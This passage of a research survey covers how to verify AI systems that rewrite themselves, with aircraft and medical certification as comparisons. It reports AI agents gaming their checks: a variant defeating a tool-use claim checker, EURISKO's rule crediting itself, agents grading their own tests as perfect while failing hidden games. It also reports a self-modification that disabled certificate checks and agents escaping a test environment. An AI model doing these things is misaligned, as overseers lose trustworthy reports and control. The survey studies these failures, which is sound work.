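where $C$ depends on $\beta$ and on how much the two groups overlap. If $\delta_n$ shrinks like $1/n^2$, or like any power of $1/n$ above the first, and the overlap satisfies a technical condition, some choice of $\beta$ makes the sum of the right-hand side finite. The total benefit is then finite as well.

A second theorem gives exact ceilings on how many safe changes the gate can accept in a fixed number of rounds. Suppose the measurements reduce to one safety score, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for unsafe changes and on 1 for safe ones. If the designers spread a total risk of 1 evenly over a million rounds, the gate may have at most a one-in-a-million chance of accepting an unsafe change in each round. This requires a minimum score of about 4.75. Even if every proposal is safe, only about 87 of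 the million will score that high. With the same total risk, the ceiling is about 9 for 100 rounds and 33 for 10,000. A total risk of 1 is generous, and reducing it to 0.05 lowers the ceiling for a million rounds to about 8.

Scrivens compares the 87 with about 500,000 acceptances for a verifier, assuming that the verifier never accepts an unsafe change and can prove that half of the safe ones are safe. In a simple example, engineers start with a version that they have proved safe with some margin $m$ and find a number $L$ that limits how much the behaviour can change per unit of change in the weights. Any version whose weights are within $m/L$ of the first version's is then safe, so the gate only has to measure that distance.

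The comparison overstates the verifier's advantage in two ways. First, all 500,000 accepted versions lie close to the first one, so they may add up to very little improvement. To move further from it, engineers would have to prove a new starting point safe. Second, $L$ is hard to find for a large network. In a demonstration on GPT-2, Scrivens estimated it from 100 random changes and multiplied the result by five as a precaution, so the guarantee still depended on tests. In that demonstration, "safe" meant only that the model had not become much worse at predicting text.

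The first theorem also has an exception when $\delta_n$ shrinks like $1/(n\ln^2 n)$. The total risk is still finite, but the best possible classifier can satisfy both conditions. The exception makes little practical difference because the ceiling for a fixed number of rounds still applies.

### Whether more evidence removes the ceiling

The worked example with Hoeffding's inequality does not contradict Scrivens, because it uses more test tasks as the rounds go on, while Scrivens assumes that the overlap between safe and unsafe changes stays fixed. The extra tasks let the example accept a true gain of 2 points with the same probability in every round, forever, even though its total risk is 5% and each round's share of that risk shrinks like $1/k^2$.

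More tests can reduce the overlap between the two bell curves. If a gate averages $r$ independent measurements, each as informative as the one safety score above, the distance between the curves grows from 1 to $\sqrt r$ standard deviations. With 23 measurements the distance is about 4.8, and the gate can accept half of the safe changes at the same risk of one in a million, which matches the assumed verifier. If the gate keeps using a single measurement under the 5% budget, it will accept fewer than one safe change in total, on average, even over an infinite number of rounds.

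Wu and colleagues reach the same conclusion. They prove that the expected number of acceptances is finite if the total error budget is finite and there is a fixed limit on how strong the evidence from any one attempt can be. They add that this may not hold for a gate that collects more evidence in later attempts. Even with a fixed limit, the bound on expected acceptances can be too large to matter. With 512 yes-or-no results per attempt, it is $2^{512}$ times the error budget.

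So the theorems are compatible, and Scrivens's result is best read as a warning against using the same tests indefinitely. TRUST avoids the ceiling differently, by not requiring the total risk to be finite. With a limit of 30%, a thousand accepted updates could include 300 bad ones.

All of this assumes that the overlap comes from measurement noise. If a safe change and an unsafe one would get the same average score on an unlimited number of test tasks, more testing cannot separate them, and Scrivens's ceiling applies in full.

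### Failures that the tests do not contain

A patch can pass its tests and still fail in use when the failure depends on a situation that the test tasks leave out. Suppose the company tests the file-store agent's patch, which reuses old approvals, on 63,500 requests from a month in which repeated requests always concerned the same files. The patch passes, and it is an improvement for requests like those, but it fails once somebody repeats a request for different files. Wu and colleagues point out that dividing time into periods, each with its own share of the budget, does not solve this problem. When the requests change, the engineers need new evidence that their test tasks represent the new requests.

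Tests on a representative sample can still miss rare catastrophes. They score each request from 0 to 1 and compare the averages, so a request on which the agent erases the whole file store counts the same as any other failed request. A patch that raises the average by 2 points but makes the agent erase the store once in a million requests will pass easily.

The company could test for catastrophes separately, but showing that they are rare takes a very large number of requests. If 63,500 representative requests produce none, the engineers can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 21,000. An agent that handles 10,000 requests a day could still cause a catastrophe about every two days. To show that the rate is below one in a million while staying within the 5% budget, the engineers would need about 3.5 million requests without a catastrophe in round 1 and 12.7 million in round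 100.

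## What happened when AI agents were allowed to rewrite themselves

EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program that rewrote its own problem-solving rules, is an early example of what goes wrong when a system can influence its own score. As Ren and colleagues explain, EURISKO stored its rules as data in the programming language Lisp, so it could edit a rule as easily as a mathematical concept. Each rule had a numerical worth that rose when it contributed to a valuable discovery. Lenat reported in 1983 that one new rule had reached almost the highest possible worth by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the system made a valuable conjecture. The rules could also have edited any safeguard written in ordinary EURISKO code, so Lenat put a small part of the program off limits to them.

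Recent agents write far better code than EURISKO did, but most still improve by proposing a change, measuring the result and building on whatever scores well.

### An archive in place of a proof

The original Gödel machine accepts a rewrite only after proving that it is worth making. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test on programming tasks. Their system starts with one simple coding agent, made up of a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. Each round has four steps:

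1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes one new feature for itself and writes the code.
3. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks, and goes on to a larger set if it does well enough.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

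The first agent solved 20% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in open-source Python projects. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that the system used during the run, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the whole benchmark. Some of that difference is probably luck, because when many agents are tested on 50 tasks, those tasks are likely to happen to suit the one that scores highest.

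Most of the improvement was real, though. The agents had learned to edit single passages instead of replacing whole files, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. These changes also helped when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the newer model, the original scaffold solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the rewritten one solved 59.5%.

When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so that each working agent replaced its predecessor, one poor rewrite made later improvements harder. With the archive, the line that led to the best SWE-bench agent included two versions that scored below their parents. A rule that every rewrite must raise the score would have rejected both. Anyone who uses such a rule to guarantee steady improvement therefore risks cutting off the line that leads to the best agent.

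In a separate experiment, the system had to stop its agents from claiming to have used tools they had not used. One variant earned a perfect score of 2.0 by defeating the check for such claims without solving the problem. The best variant without such a trick scored 1.67, so selecting by score alone would have meant choosing the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and found that this kind of cheating was more common when the code was visible.

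### How well a version's score predicts its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is built on the assumption that an agent that is better at programming is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this assumption on the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system called SICA. After each run, they compared the score the system had used to judge each agent with the best score among that agent's descendants. The correlations were between 0.27 and 0.44, so an agent's own score accounted for only about 8% to 20% of the variation in its best descendant's score.

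The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by the results of its whole family:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a)=\frac{\text{tasks passed by } a \text{ and its descendants}}{\text{tasks attempted by } a \text{ and its descendants}}.$$

Suppose agent A passes 5 of 10 tasks and its descendants pass 6 of 30, while agent B passes 4 of 10 and its descendants pass 18 of 30. A's own score is higher, but its family rating is 11/40 (0.28), compared with 22/40 (0.55) for B. The system is therefore more likely to build on B.

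The Huxley-Gödel Machine's rating of an agent correlated with the best result among its descendants, at 0.78 on SWE-bench tasks and 0.63 on Polyglot, even though Wang and colleagues left out the branch that contained the best descendant. Its best final agent was only slightly better than those of earlier systems, solving 34 of 60 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 32 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's and 30 for SICA's. The reduction in computation is more convincing, with the Huxley-Gödel Machine using 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine 1,231.

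However, a gate has to accept or reject a new version before that version has any descendants, when the family rating is just the version's own score. The high correlations show that some families do better than others and that this becomes visible after a few generations, but not that anyone can predict what a newly proposed version will lead to. A company could let a patched agent produce several generations in isolation before installing the patch, but it would have to pay for all of them.

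### Rewriting the method of improvement

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could not change their instructions for finding improvements. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program in which one part performs tasks and another part can rewrite the whole program, including itself.

Letting agents change the part of themselves that does the rewriting helped most outside programming, where being good at the task may not help an agent edit code. One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. Over five runs, the best agents had a median accuracy of 71% on new papers, while a system whose rewriting part stayed fixed still had a median of 0% after the same number of rounds. The first agent also scored 0%, but only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so comparing the best agents with it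 is misleading. The original Darwin Gödel Machine reached 59% when people adapted its instructions to the task, and the difference from 71% was not statistically significant.

The hyperagents had given themselves a lasting memory and a way to track their performance. Zhang and colleagues then moved them to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and froze the rewriting part. The transferred hyperagents produced much better graders within 50 rounds, while the initial hyperagent made almost no progress. Nearly all of the benefit came from the rewriting part. This is good evidence that a system can get better at improving itself, but not that self-improvement accelerates. The language models, the tests and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed.

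*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment closer to AI research. Its system, AIDE², improves an agent that itself improves code, such as code that trains a model. The inner agent gets one set of scores while it works, and the outer loop evaluates it on hidden data. Every version has the same budget, so none can win by using more.

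In eight days AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the average hidden score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, a subject not included in the run.

It is less clear whether this was self-improvement in the full sense, because the engineers' agent proposed all the rewrites in that run. Srikanth and colleagues tested whether an improved agent would do this job better by putting one from the middle of the run in charge of the outer loop. Over three runs, its average final score was 0.780, compared with 0.782 for the engineers' agent. They call the result inconclusive because there were so few runs.

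Two more complete runs of the main experiment also found improvements, but accepted only two and four rewrites. On the weather task, two agents from different stages of the first run arrived at nearly the same solution every time. The general direction was therefore fairly stable, but the number of accepted rewrites was hard to predict. AIDE² also accepts any version with a higher measured score, without the error budget of a statistical gate, so one lucky result can become the starting point for all later rewrites.

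The code became hard to understand as well. Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which parts of the final agent mattered and which were leftovers. One of its safeguards was supposed to avoid picking solutions with lucky scores, but when they replayed its decisions, they found that the safeguard had never changed a choice.

Another rewrite repaired a scoring script that abandoned all its test cases if one failed. Srikanth and colleagues note that the system fixed the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. That is encouraging, but it also means a rewrite could affect the scoring, which a trusted core is meant to prevent.

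### New network designs, and models that stayed the same

AI systems have also designed neural networks. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu et al., 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system that proposed network layouts, trained them, analysed the results and used what it learned in its next proposal. It worked on linear attention, an alternative to the mechanism that standard language models use to relate each word to earlier ones. Linear attention needs less computation. In 1,773 experiments, ASI-Arch found 105 layouts that outperformed existing linear attention designs. Its best layout improved on DeltaNet, an earlier design, by nearly three times as much as the well-known, human-designed Mamba2 did.

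*ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports a 0.97-point gain over DeltaNet. It also mentions 105 layouts, so this is probably the same result. Its new results include AI-designed learning algorithms that beat a standard method by up to 12.5 points on competition mathematics.

These systems changed network layouts and learning rules, but the networks they produced did not replace the language model that designed them. The experiments show that AI can design a successor, but not what happens when that successor designs the next one.

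The agents that rewrote their own code had the opposite limitation, because they kept the same language models throughout. Changes to the code around a model are easier to inspect and undo than changes to the model itself, so these experiments are weak evidence about how predictable deeper changes would be.

They also don't show whether the agents gained new abilities or just made better use of the model they had. Lu separates the two in the experiment on repairing small logic programs. When the agent used the checker's counterexamples to skip hopeless repairs, it needed about 10 checks on average instead of 1,094, but it could solve exactly the same tasks. On a benchmark that limits attempts, this reduction in checks would look like a large gain in ability.

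### Agents that write their own tests

People chose the benchmarks in all the experiments with self-rewriting agents described so far. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) let the agents write the tests too. Each agent received a weak program for playing an Atari video game and a few tests for it. It could rewrite both over ten rounds, and it saw only the results of its own tests. Guo and colleagues also ran the programs in hidden games that behaved slightly differently, such as by sometimes repeating the previous action.

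The experiment covered seven language models and five games. All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agents' own tests, yet 15 of them played worse than random in the hidden games. Six of the 15 were in Pong, where they could be only slightly worse than random because random play scores −20.7 and the worst possible score is −21. The clearest failures were in other games. GPT-5.5 gave itself a perfect score in all five games, but its final program for Seaquest scored 0, while random play scores 68.

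Guo and colleagues conclude that an agent's ability changes how it fails. Weaker agents tend to find a useful strategy and then overwrite it, while their easy tests keep passing. Stronger agents are more stable, but test their programs under the wrong conditions. The paper's figures for the game Breakout only partly support this. In one set of runs without a gate, GPT-5.5's program dropped 9.5 points from its best round to finish at 7.5, one of the largest drops among the four models.

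There is a limit to what any gate can achieve with only the evidence that the agent sees. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that the gate rejects a harmless change, and $\beta$ the chance that it accepts a harmful one. Let $d$ measure how differently the evidence is distributed in the two cases, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. Guo and colleagues prove that

$$\alpha+\beta\ge 1-d.$$

If $d$ is 0.1 and the gate wrongly rejects 20% of harmless changes, it will let through at least 70% of harmful ones. The gate can improve on this limit only by using a different kind of evidence.

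One remedy is a hidden audit. Before a new version replaces the current one, both play games that the agent never sees, and the audit rejects the new version if it does clearly worse. The agent learns only whether the new version passed. On Breakout, the audit raised the final score for all six models tested, for instance from 7.9 to 30.0 for Gemini-3-Flash. Letting the agents see the audit's scores made the results worse for five models and no better for the sixth.

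Those runs did not control for the number of proposals. In a smaller comparison that did, the average final score was 7.7 without a gate, 13.9 with a gate that used the agents' own tests, and 15.4 with the hidden audit. Keeping the old version whenever a new one failed the agents' own tests therefore produced about four-fifths of the hidden audit's improvement without any outside evidence. This result is milder than the paper's title suggests, and it is rough, because GPT-5.5 with the gate based on its own tests finished at 7.2 in the first set of runs and 19.9 in the second.

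The hidden audit can also accept a worse version of the program. In one long run, it accepted a version that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the score in the separate hidden games from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later proposals, so the program's score in those games stayed at 13.8.

### Getting worse with every accepted step

A gate can make this kind of mistake at every step, even if its measurements are exact and nobody is trying to fool it. Moser and colleagues prove this as their Proposition 2. Suppose the company tests its file-store agent's planner on six requests, and counts a plan only if it is correct and arrives within ten seconds. People would be happy to wait longer, so the true score counts every correct plan. Each update makes one slow plan fast and gets another request wrong:

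| Version | Correct and fast | Correct but slow | Wrong | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts all three updates because each one raises the timed score, but the planner goes from handling every request correctly to handling only half correctly. The same construction works for any even number of requests. With 200, the timed score rises from 0 to 100 while the true score falls from 200 to 100.

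Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the test with a longer time limit. With a one-minute limit, version 0 would score 6 and version 1 would score 5, so the loss would be obvious. They don't say how fast the true score could fall if the system proposing the updates learned when to expect the longer tests.

The damage in this example is limited. A plan that is correct within ten seconds is also correct without a time limit, so the true score can never be lower than the timed one. Tests that an agent writes for itself don't guarantee a minimum true score, which is how GPT-5.5 could score perfectly on its own tests and get 0 in the hidden games.

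### Losing safety along the way

A system can also become less safe while its abilities really improve. The 2025 paper *Your Agent May Misevolve* introduced the term "misevolution" for harmful changes that arise as an agent improves itself. It examined four sources of such changes: further training of the model, accumulated memories, tools the agent makes or adopts, and changes to its workflow. The paper found risks in all four, even in agents built on leading models. In one example, a customer-service agent remembers that refunds led to good ratings and starts to offer refunds customers have not asked for.

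*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a model's safety can weaken without an attack, either through training on harmless data or through accumulated experience. The experiments with fixed language models rule out the training route.

Bad test tasks can also do lasting damage. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno with the hyperagents. Some of the benchmark tasks involved websites with certificates that no outside authority had vouched for. Programs normally check certificates to confirm they have reached the right site. The rewriting part of the hyperagent added a standing instruction to skip this check, and later versions inherited it. Those versions wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks and kept doing so after more rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark. A benchmark that measures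 only whether the code works does not reward removing such an instruction.

AIDE² changed in the other direction. Srikanth and colleagues asked its agents to speed up small programs for graphics chips, then checked whether the gains survived when the programs were part of a real training run. The first agent improved the test score without a matching real gain in 55% of cases (about 21 of 38), and the last agent did so in 32% (about 12 of 38). The engineers' agent did so in 39%. AIDE² had not selected for this decrease, and Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which rewrites had caused it, so there is little reason to expect it from the next run.

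Few experiments measure such side effects. According to Pu and colleagues, researchers who study systems that revise and reuse their own methods of improvement mostly measure gains in capability. They pay less attention to whether safety constraints still hold after the revisions and whether people can still intervene.

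## How aircraft and medical regulators certify systems that adapt

Since the 1960s, engineers have flown aircraft with controllers that adjust themselves, usually with a pilot on board. These controllers change only their own numerical settings, the shallowest kind of self-modification, but they do it many times a second and nobody reviews each change. Regulators of aircraft and medical devices have since had to decide how much self-adjustment they can approve in advance.

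### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research plane that made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968. It flew from fairly dense air to the edge of space, and its control surfaces had much less effect in thin air. Its controller therefore needed different gains at different heights. A gain is how strongly the controller reacts to an error. A gain that is too low makes the plane sluggish, and one that is too high makes it oscillate. Pilots selected the gains on two of the three X-15s. The third had a controller called the MH-96, which set its own gains.

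Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reconstructed how it worked. The controller calculated

$$y=|G_f\,\delta_{ad}|-k_{set},$$

where $\delta_{ad}$ is the controller's own output, $G_f$ is a filter that passes only oscillations at about the frequency where trouble would show up, and $k_{set}$ is the largest acceptable oscillation. If $y$ was positive, the controller lowered the gain. Otherwise it raised the gain, so it always worked close to the point of instability. Pilots rated the third X-15 at least as highly as the other two, especially during re-entry, and engineers did not have to work out the gains for every flight condition beforehand.

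On 15 November 1967 this aircraft broke up and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, describes the sequence of events. About a minute after launch, arcing in an experiment's motor disturbed the plane's electrical system. Adams reported malfunction lights, but ground control kept telling him that the flight looked good. The plane drifted off its heading and went into a spin. It came out of the spin in an upside-down dive, and seven seconds later the MH-96 began to oscillate, driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The plane started to break up 17 seconds after that.

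Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical fault started the accident and that the loads from the controller's oscillation destroyed the aircraft. The MH-96 had a known tendency to oscillate near its maximum gain. The Flight Research Center's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* lists limits on actuator speed among the problems found before the system flew. Adams was supposed to disengage the MH-96 when he switched to manual control, and doing so would probably have prevented the oscillation. This fallback depended on a pilot with an extremely high workload remembering to use it.

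*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only one in aerospace to have killed a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. That is a good record, but it covers few vehicles because adaptive control has mostly stayed in research.

### What a stability proof covers

Engineers had no proof that the MH-96's adjustments would settle down. They often have one for later controllers, usually by a method named after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. They define a quantity, similar to energy, that is zero when the aircraft behaves as intended and grows with the error and with the distance of the adjustable numbers from their ideal values. If they can show that the adaptation rule never lets this quantity increase, neither the error nor the adjustable numbers can grow without limit.

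Dydek and colleagues designed such a controller for the X-15. It compares the aircraft's motion with that of a reference model, which represents the desired behaviour, and adapts to reduce the difference $e$. Part of this difference, $e_\Delta$, arises because a control surface can deflect only so far. If the controller adapted to that part too, it would keep commanding more deflection from a surface already at its limit, so it adapts only to $e-e_\Delta$.

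Dydek and colleagues then simulated the accident, representing the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated MH-96 lost control of the aircraft, while the new controller completed the manoeuvre. They infer that all 200 or so flights would have been safe with a modern controller. This goes too far, because the 80% loss is an assumption about what the fault did, and the simulation did not reproduce Adams's recovery from the spin. A stability proof also does not protect against unreliable instruments or a ground crew that overlooks warnings.

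Orr and VanZwieten, in *Robust, Practical Adaptive Control for Launch Vehicles*, consider many adaptive designs infeasible for high-risk vehicles. Their reasons are that the stability analysis can be intractable for complex vehicle models and that some methods cannot be reconciled with the classical requirements used in certification.

### Limits, monitors and a simple fallback

NASA's later research flights show what engineers add when they have a proof and still don't trust the system. In 2006 two pilots flew a modified F-15 fighter, the NF-15B, with small neural networks that learned during the flight. The purpose was to help a pilot control a damaged aircraft without first identifying the damage. Larson, Burken and colleagues, in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, give the rule for updating the network's weights $W$:

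$$\dot W=-G\,\big(Z B_a+L\,|Z|\,W\big).$$

$Z$ measures the current error, $B_a$ contains the network's inputs, and $G$ sets the speed of learning. The first term changes the weights to reduce the error. The second term, with strength $L$, pulls the weights back towards zero so they cannot keep growing. A Lyapunov proof guaranteed that the error and the weights would stay bounded. But a bounded error can still be large enough to break a wing, and the proof assumed a working computer. The network ran on a single computer, while the conventional controller ran on four redundant channels.

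The engineers therefore limited how the network could adapt. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control* (Bomben, Smolka and colleagues) describes caps on the size of the weights and "dead zones" that stopped the network from learning from small errors. If a monitor detected a problem, the aircraft returned automatically to the conventional controller.

The first monitor measured the aircraft's motion and switched the network off when a quantity such as acceleration passed a limit. In simulation, the engineers made the network suddenly command a full pitch-up. The monitor switched it off at 6 g (six times normal gravity), but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a similar test in roll, the monitor never switched the network off because the sideways acceleration stayed below its limit.

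Larson and colleagues solved this by monitoring the network's commands instead of their effects. Their "floating limiter" sets a window around the current command. The command can change as fast as the control surfaces allow within the window, but the window itself can move only slowly. Over time it can move a long way, which is necessary when the aircraft is damaged. A command that keeps moving in one direction soon reaches the edge of the window, where the limiter slows it down and stops the learning. If the command stays at the edge, the conventional controller takes over within about a quarter of a second. In the pitch-up test, the peak fell to about 2.3 g. The engineers checked the limiter by simulating a failure at every half-second of each planned manoeuvre, which took 40 runs for a 20-second manoeuvre.

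Bomben and colleagues had also wanted an onboard monitor that calculated the loads on the airframe, but the flight computer did not have enough memory for it. In retrospect, they write, the loads model was not accurate enough anyway, since they had to adjust its limits after comparing it with flight measurements. A monitor based on a model needs as much checking as any other part of the trusted core.

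The limits kept the flights safe, but the adaptation did not always help. Pilots rated the handling from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). With one tail surface frozen in its normal position, the network improved one pilot's rating for getting a target in the gunsight from 5 to 3. With the surface frozen two degrees off that position, the other pilot's rating for holding the target in pitch worsened from 2.5 to 6. Bosworth reports in *F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System* that the network reduced unwanted motion between axes but made it easier for a pilot's corrections to turn into an oscillation. Bosworth attributes the oscillation problem to an interaction between two adapting systems, since the pilot was also learning to compensate for the damage. The controller treats the pilot's stick movements as external commands, so its stability proof does not cover this interaction.

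### Systems that have learned and systems that are still learning

The most important distinction for certification is between systems that finish training before they fly and systems that keep changing in operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls the first "learned AI" and the second "learning AI" in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. A manufacturer may collect flight data and train a better version of a learned system, but each new version has to go through safety assurance again. The FAA notes that this limits how often manufacturers can update.

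Nobody can separately assess every version of a system that keeps learning in use, so assurance would have to cover the learning process. The FAA treats assurance of such systems as a research topic and suggests that it may need new regulations, perhaps with active monitoring or repeated certification. Even systems that stop learning before deployment do not fit the existing rules well, because aviation engineers normally trace every part of a design back to a requirement, and they can't do that for the weights of a neural network.

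The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is stricter about learning in flight. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments" at this stage. Training must happen offline, and updates go through a controlled and documented process. This position is part of EASA's November 2025 proposal for detailed AI specifications. According to Halldale, a second proposal is to connect those specifications to the existing aviation rules. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and operations with no human user present. Neither reinforcement learning nor operating without a user requires learning in flight, because a system can finish its training on the ground.

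In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) suggests that an AI tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies everything it produces. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool needs approval in proportion to the risk. An AI that only proposes changes to aircraft software could therefore go without certification, provided that a process independent of the AI fully verifies every proposed change.

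### Approving medical updates before they exist

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone further than the aviation authorities in approving changes ahead of time. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. An AI device that improves with more data could need a new review for every retraining. Congress therefore gave the FDA explicit authority in December 2022 to approve planned changes together with the device, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

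A plan has three parts. First, the manufacturer describes the specific modifications it intends to make. Second, it sets out a protocol for making and testing them, including the data, the retraining method, the pass marks and how updates reach users. Third, it weighs the benefits and risks of each modification, alone and in combination with the others, in an impact assessment. If an update fails its test, the manufacturer may not release it under the plan. The guidance also allows updates that the software installs automatically, so a plan could in principle cover a device that keeps learning in use.

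In February 2020, before the law existed, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps users take ultrasound images of the heart, with a plan for future modifications.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in brain scans, and the authorised version finds 92% of bleeds. The company's plan allows it to retrain the same network on scans from more hospitals. Each retrained version must find at least 920 of 1,000 confirmed bleeds in scans not used in training, without raising more false alarms than the authorised version. If a retrained version finds 934 and passes the false-alarm test, the company can release it without another submission.

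The company's engineers then build a network with a new architecture that finds 950 on the same test. The plan doesn't cover this network, even though it did better. The approved protocol describes how to retrain the old network, and the impact assessment covers what could go wrong when that network is given new data. Neither addresses the new network's own weaknesses, which the old test might miss, so the company would need a new review. It could have named one particular alternative network in the original plan, with suitable tests, but a plan for "any better architecture" would give the FDA nothing specific to assess.

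The pass mark in this example is always set relative to the authorised version. This guards against "bio-creep", the gradual decline in performance that can occur when each update only has to perform nearly as well as the previous one.

### Software that updates its own safety argument

Some researchers want the evidence to change with the system. Danny Weyns and colleagues use the term "perpetual assurances" for evidence that people and the software produce throughout a system's life. One form is the dynamic assurance case, a safety case with gaps that the system fills in as it runs.

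Radu Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues demonstrated this in 2018 with a simulated underwater vehicle that surveys the ocean. The vehicle can switch each of its sensors on or off and change its speed. It has to take at least 20 accurate measurements in every 10 metres and use no more than 120 joules on its sensors over that distance. Before the mission, the engineers verify the controller's general logic and write the parts of the safety argument that will not change. During the mission, the controller does the rest:

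1. It notices that a sensor has slowed down and updates its mathematical model of that sensor.
2. It uses a model checker, a program that calculates whether a model meets a requirement, on the available combinations of sensors and speed.
3. It selects the best combination that meets both requirements and adds the result to the safety argument as evidence.
4. If it finds no suitable combination within two seconds, it stops the vehicle.

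The new evidence is only as reliable as the model of the sensors. If a sensor returns wrong readings at the normal rate, the controller may not update anything. The controller can choose among configurations, but it cannot add a new sensor or rewrite the model checker.

### Certifying a set of changes

These methods all replace an open-ended process with a bounded set of permitted versions. Write $\Theta$ for that set and $\theta_t$ for the version running at time $t$. In the ideal case, engineers establish

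$$\mathrm{Safe}(\theta)\ \text{ for every } \theta\in\Theta,\qquad\text{and}\qquad \theta_t\in\Theta\ \text{ for every } t.$$

Every update then keeps the system within $\Theta$. The NF-15B approximates this guarantee by limiting weights and commands, and it can fall back on the conventional controller. The FDA's plans give a weaker guarantee, because the manufacturer tests each version as it arrives, and the risk of wrongly accepting at least one grows with the number of updates.

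Even a small set of configurations can be too large to test fully. The NF-15B's cockpit settings allowed about 450, and the team tested and flew only a small subset. The set also has to include whatever else changes around the system. NASA had not required environmental testing of the experiment that caused the X-15's electrical fault, because nobody had classed the experiment as critical to the flight.

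Approving changes in advance is hardest for systems whose main value is finding changes nobody anticipated. A plan that listed the permitted changes would have blocked any improvement the Darwin Gödel Machine found that was not on the list. Engineers can instead permit any change that satisfies a given property, as the makers of verified compilers do with a proved invariant, but they must be able to write that property down. AI companies face the same difficulty when they write safety cases to cover models that do not exist yet.

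A general-purpose agent may also lack a good fallback. The NF-15B could return to a conventional controller that could fly the plane, and the underwater vehicle could stop. Returning the file-store agent to an old planner would be too late to save files it had already deleted, just as the NF-15B's first monitor switched the network off too late. The aircraft engineers solved their problem by finding that a command that kept pushing in one direction revealed the failure before the damage occurred. When an agent writes its own plans, each harmful step may look like an ordinary one.

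## How tractable experts think the problem is

Experts disagree about whether anyone can verify a self-modifying system, but they mostly accept the same theorems. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, concludes that nobody will be able to control a system that keeps improving itself. The physicist Max Tegmark concludes that people should build only systems they can prove things about. They differ over how much a guarantee has to cover and what would happen after a mistake.

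### Impossible in principle

In September 2026, Yampolskiy said on the podcast The Great Simplification that controlling a superintelligence would require a "perpetual safety machine". He thinks such a machine is as impossible as perpetual motion, because it would have to never make a mistake, no matter how much the AI improved itself or who tried to misuse it.

Yampolskiy's older argument was that every checker needs a checker of its own. In the interview he relies more on the difficulty of predicting how a system will fail. A tester can list in advance how a flight-booking program might fail, such as by booking a departure after the date the traveller has to arrive. Nobody can write such a list for a system that does new physics, because nobody knows what it will invent. A capable system could also escape while people are still testing it.

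This is a good argument against promising that every invention will be harmless, but a weaker one against narrower guarantees. Engineers don't need to know what a physics system will discover to show that it cannot send files out of its laboratory, but they do need to understand the laboratory's network completely. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 used flaws that nobody there knew about.

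Yampolskiy thinks a high probability of correctness, which is enough for most technology, is not enough for superintelligence. He says people have never managed to make a safe human being either, but a group can restrain one dangerous person because humans have roughly equal abilities, whereas it could not restrain something a million times smarter.

### Possible, but the theory is missing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Abram Demski have treated trust between an AI and its successors as a problem that mathematics might solve. Researchers in this tradition did not promise certainty. Yampolskiy quotes a 2013 statement by Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, that nobody could ever build an AI that was "provably friendly" in the strongest sense, because the formal reasoning might contain an error.

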